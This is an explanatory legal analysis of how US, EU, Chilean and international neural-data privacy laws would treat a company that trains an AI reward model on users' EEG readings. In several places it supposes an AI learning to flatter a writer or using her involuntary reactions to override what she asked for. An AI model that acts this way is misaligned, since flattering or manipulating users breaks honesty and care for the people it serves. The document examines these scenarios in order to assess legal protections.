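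If the company asks for consent, it can't hide the request in its general terms of use. Connecticut and Vermont define consent as a clear affirmative act that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Agreement obtained through manipulative design doesn't count.

Their privacy notices must also disclose whether the company uses personal data to train large language models. Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute* lists this among Connecticut's changes. The reward model might not be a large language model itself, and Vermont's act does not define the term. But the company would use the reward model's scores to train one, so it should make the disclosure.

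The writer would have limited protection against pressure to agree. Vermont bars companies from charging people more because they use their privacy rights, but it allows different prices in a voluntary rewards or discount programme. A discount for wearing the headset might therefore be lawful.

Another Vermont law, the General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), recognises rights to mental and neural data privacy, freedom of thought, and protection from unauthorised access to brain activity, but it imposes no duties on companies and sets no penalties. It requires a state advisory council to recommend further protections by 15 January 2027.

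According to Cooley, the original bill would have barred devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent. The ban would have covered a device that detected the writer leaning towards the flattering reply and selected it before she had decided. Legislators removed the provision before passing the bill.

### Deleting the data and the model

The writer may change her mind after a year. In Vermont, withdrawing consent must be at least as easy as giving it, and the company must stop processing her data within 15 days of her request. She can also ask it to delete her data. Future of Privacy Forum's *Perseverance Pays Off for Vermont Privacy Efforts* describes these and her other rights, including access to inferences the company has drawn about her.

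The right to deletion covers more than the raw EEG. Vermont's definition of personal data includes derived data that can reasonably be linked to a person, so a "satisfied" label stored with her account would count. But she probably couldn't use this right to make the company retrain the reward model, because training has mixed her labels with thousands of other people's, and the resulting numbers usually can't be linked to her.

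The company could also try to exempt the labels from the law by de-identifying them. It would have to ensure that nobody could reasonably link them to her, promise publicly not to re-identify them, and bind anyone who received them to the same rules. Removing her name would not be enough, because a label is useful for training only when the company keeps it with the reply it describes, and a reply about her second chapter may identify her by quoting her unpublished novel.

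The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may be able to go further than the states. It has no special authority over neural data, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos, along with some of the photos. If the headset company promised that EEG would never leave the device and then trained a reward model on it, the FTC could seek a similar order. The FTC would have a much weaker case if the company disclosed everything and obtained valid consent.

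The MIND Act, announced by three Democratic senators in September 2025, would direct the FTC to study neural data and recommend how to govern it, so it would not itself stop the headset. The SECURE Data Act, also proposed in Congress, would change the outcome more, because it would override state law. EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026) argues that the SECURE Data Act would prevent states from strengthening their protections as technology changes. EPIC campaigns for stronger privacy laws, and companies that must comply with many different state definitions would see more benefit in a single national rule.

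### Paid raters

The state laws give the least protection to the people who may wear EEG headsets first. Connecticut and Vermont exclude anyone acting in an employment or commercial role, including contractors, from their definition of a consumer. If a company pays raters to wear headsets while they compare an AI's answers, the consent rules for neural data in those acts probably don't protect them. Someone using a headset at home would have more protection, although a paid rater may find it harder to refuse to wear one.

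California's privacy law covers workers but doesn't require consent in advance. As introduced, a 2026 California bill, AB 1883, would prohibit employers from using surveillance tools that collect neural data and would let workers sue, according to a survey by Cooley (2026). An Illinois bill, SB 2994, would bar employers from requiring neurotechnology as a condition of a job and from basing employment decisions on the data. Legislators in six states introduced nine neural-data bills, including these two, in the first six weeks of 2026.

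The European Union has a much stronger rule. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes physiological measurements, and its introductory text lists satisfaction as an emotion. A company that made its employees wear the headset while rating answers would therefore probably break the law, and their consent would not be a defence.

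The ban may not cover everything a decoder could detect. The same introductory text excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so detecting that a rater is tired would be easier to defend than detecting that she is pleased. It is less clear how the Act would treat confusion or a lack of confidence. The Act also exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Academic experiments could qualify, but a company training a commercial reward model couldn't easily rely on that exemption.

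### Customers in Europe

The AI Act does not ban the headset for customers at home. It classifies most permitted emotion recognition as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. It also requires whoever uses the system to inform the people exposed to it. A separate ban on manipulative AI could apply if the company used the readings to distort the writer's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm. An AI that learned to flatter her would not automatically meet that test.

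The company would also have to comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has no separate category for neural data. EEG linked to the writer's account is personal data. If it reveals something about her health, it is also health data, which has stronger protection. Months of readings could reveal depression, so the safest course is to get the explicit consent that health data normally requires.

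That consent must be specific, so agreeing to personalised replies would not cover training a model for everyone. The company would also struggle to show that she had agreed freely if it only let her use the AI on the condition that she consent to training the service didn't need. She could withdraw her consent at any time and ask the company to delete her data.

European regulators may also be able to order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data, according to a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. As with the FTC, this power applies to companies that broke the rules during training, and it doesn't give every user who later withdraws consent the right to have the model destroyed.

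The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, published advice on neuro-AI in September 2026. The group can't make law, so its advice could influence future legislation but doesn't change what the headset company may do now.

### Guido Girardi's headset

The best-known ruling on consumer brain data comes from Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, then bought an EEG headset made by the American company Emotiv. He used the free version of its software, which stored his recordings in the company's cloud but didn't let him export them. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and it used anonymised data for research.

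In August 2023 the Chilean Supreme Court ruled for Girardi. It held that research use required specific prior consent, which Emotiv couldn't infer from his consent to use the product. The court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the device.

The headset company in the test case would face the same objection if it relied on general terms of use. It would be in a better position if the writer had separately agreed to the training. But the ruling did not decide whether a company must delete a model trained on someone's brain data, and Chilean judgments generally bind only the parties. The ruling still shows how a court can use constitutional rights to protect a user when ordinary data law has no rule written for brain signals.

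### International texts

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It emphasises informed consent and warns about neurotechnology at work, where employees may not feel free to refuse it. It contains no enforceable prohibitions, as Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts* (2026) points out. It does give governments a common starting point for their own laws.

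Stanford Law School also identifies a weakness in relying on consent, because people may not fully understand or control the probabilistic inferences that neurotechnology produces about their mental states. The writer can understand that the headset will score her reactions, but she can hardly judge what a 70% probability of satisfaction means or how the company will combine thousands of such scores.

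The OECD published a paper on governing neurodata in October 2026, and a UN report followed that month. Neither binds companies or governments. Human rights treaties that protect privacy and freedom of thought bind the states that have ratified them, but a user would normally need national law to enforce those rights against a company. For the headset company, the international texts mainly indicate what legislators may require later.

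### Signals that escape the definitions

A developer could avoid many of these rules by changing the source of the signal. A wristband can pick up the electrical activity of muscles, and a camera can track the writer's gaze and pupils. An encoding model such as TRIBE v2 can predict a brain response to a reply without recording her. The table gives the most natural reading of each law, but courts may read some differently.

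| Law | Muscle signals at the wrist | Gaze and pupil size | Brain response predicted from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Arguably neural data | Probably not | No |
| Colorado | Arguably, if used for identification | Probably not | No |
| Montana | Unclear, because it excludes "motor activity" | No for pupil size, probably not for gaze | Possibly |
| Connecticut and Vermont | Probably not | Probably not | No |
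| EU rules on emotion recognition | Yes, if used to infer emotions | Yes, if used to infer emotions | Probably not |

The wristband is hard to classify because nerve signals make muscles move. Under a definition that includes the peripheral nervous system, its readings might count as measurements of nerve activity or merely of the muscles. Victory points out that a broad definition could technically cover the movement of a computer mouse. To avoid that result, Montana excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, such as breathing rate and pupil dilation, and California excludes neural data inferred from nonneural information.

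Most definitions of neural data don't cover predicted brain responses, because nobody has measured the writer's nervous system. Montana's may be an exception, since it also includes "data associated with neural activity", which arguably describes a predicted response. Even if it does, Montana's law wouldn't bind an ordinary AI company.

Delaware's new law could apply more broadly because it treats inferences as sensitive when a company uses them to reveal or identify a sensitive category, and neural data is now one of those categories. If the company predicted the writer's own brain response from her messages, she could argue that it had inferred her neural data. Her argument would be weaker if the model predicted only the average person's response to a reply, because that prediction wouldn't be specific to her. Adapting the model to her would strengthen the argument.

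Privacy law still applies to these substitutes. Gaze data linked to the writer's account is personal data, so she would usually have a right to access or delete it. But the company would avoid the stricter consent rules for neural data, even if it learned as much about her satisfaction from the camera as from the headset.

### Should the law follow the source or the use?

Legal scholars disagree about whether neural data should have special rules. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from enough. He explains that many definitions leave out the peripheral nervous system, and that companies can learn a great deal about mental activity from data that isn't neural. He wants a broader change in how the law regulates the collection and use of personal data. José Muñoz also argued in *The Transmitter*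 in October 2026 that the law should focus on inferences and uses instead of the source of the data.

The headset case supports much of this criticism. If the harm is that an AI uses the writer's involuntary reactions against her stated wishes, it makes little difference whether the company detected those reactions with electrodes or a camera. Victory adds that rules for brain data alone can encourage people to believe such data is unique and to overestimate what the technology can do.

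The Neurorights Foundation defends narrower rules that leave out inferences from other biosensors, partly on political grounds. The first four state laws passed with large majorities, including votes of 76–0 in the California Assembly and 99–0 in the Montana House. According to the foundation, all four states considered protecting these inferences and rejected the idea, and each type of sensor has companies ready to oppose regulation. The foundation also considers this data much less sensitive than neural data. In 2025, the American Medical Association's policy-making body took a similar position on how to define neural data, calling inferences from other sensors a distinct category with its own regulatory needs.

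Those votes show that narrow laws are easier to pass, which is a good reason to start with them, but not that a camera is less intrusive than an EEG cap. The foundation's claim about sensitivity also depends on what a company infers from the data. A heart-rate record that reveals panic attacks may be more sensitive than an EEG reading that shows only whether someone is awake.

A better argument for regulating the source is that a company can collect neural data today and discover years later how to learn something new from it. *Integrating Mental Privacy within Data Protection Laws* compares neural data to genetic data, which poses the same problem and also has its own laws. A rule about the source applies when the headset is switched on, while a rule about uses applies only once the company draws the inference, by which time it may have stored the recordings for years or sold them. A rule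 about the source is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can see that a device has electrodes but can't easily see what a company has inferred on its own servers.

Rules about uses can be too broad. If the law required special consent for every inference about satisfaction, it would cover a shop that notices which products people return and an AI that apologises when a user types in capitals. Legislators would have to separate these from the uses that worry them. The EU's workplace ban does this by specifying a setting, a type of inference and a type of data. It covers wristbands and cameras as well as headsets, but because it applies only to biometric data, it leaves out predictions made from text alone.

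The two approaches can work together. For the headset, a source rule could require specific consent to record EEG and limit how long the company keeps the raw signal. A use rule could stop the company from using any involuntary reaction, however obtained, to override what the writer asked for. Existing laws provide parts of the source rule but very little of the use rule. American states may get a common model for such rules. Nita Farahany, the ethicist who argues for cognitive liberty, chairs a Uniform Law Commission study committee working on a proposal for how states should regulate neural privacy, according to The Record's *What brain privacy will look like in the age of neurotech*.
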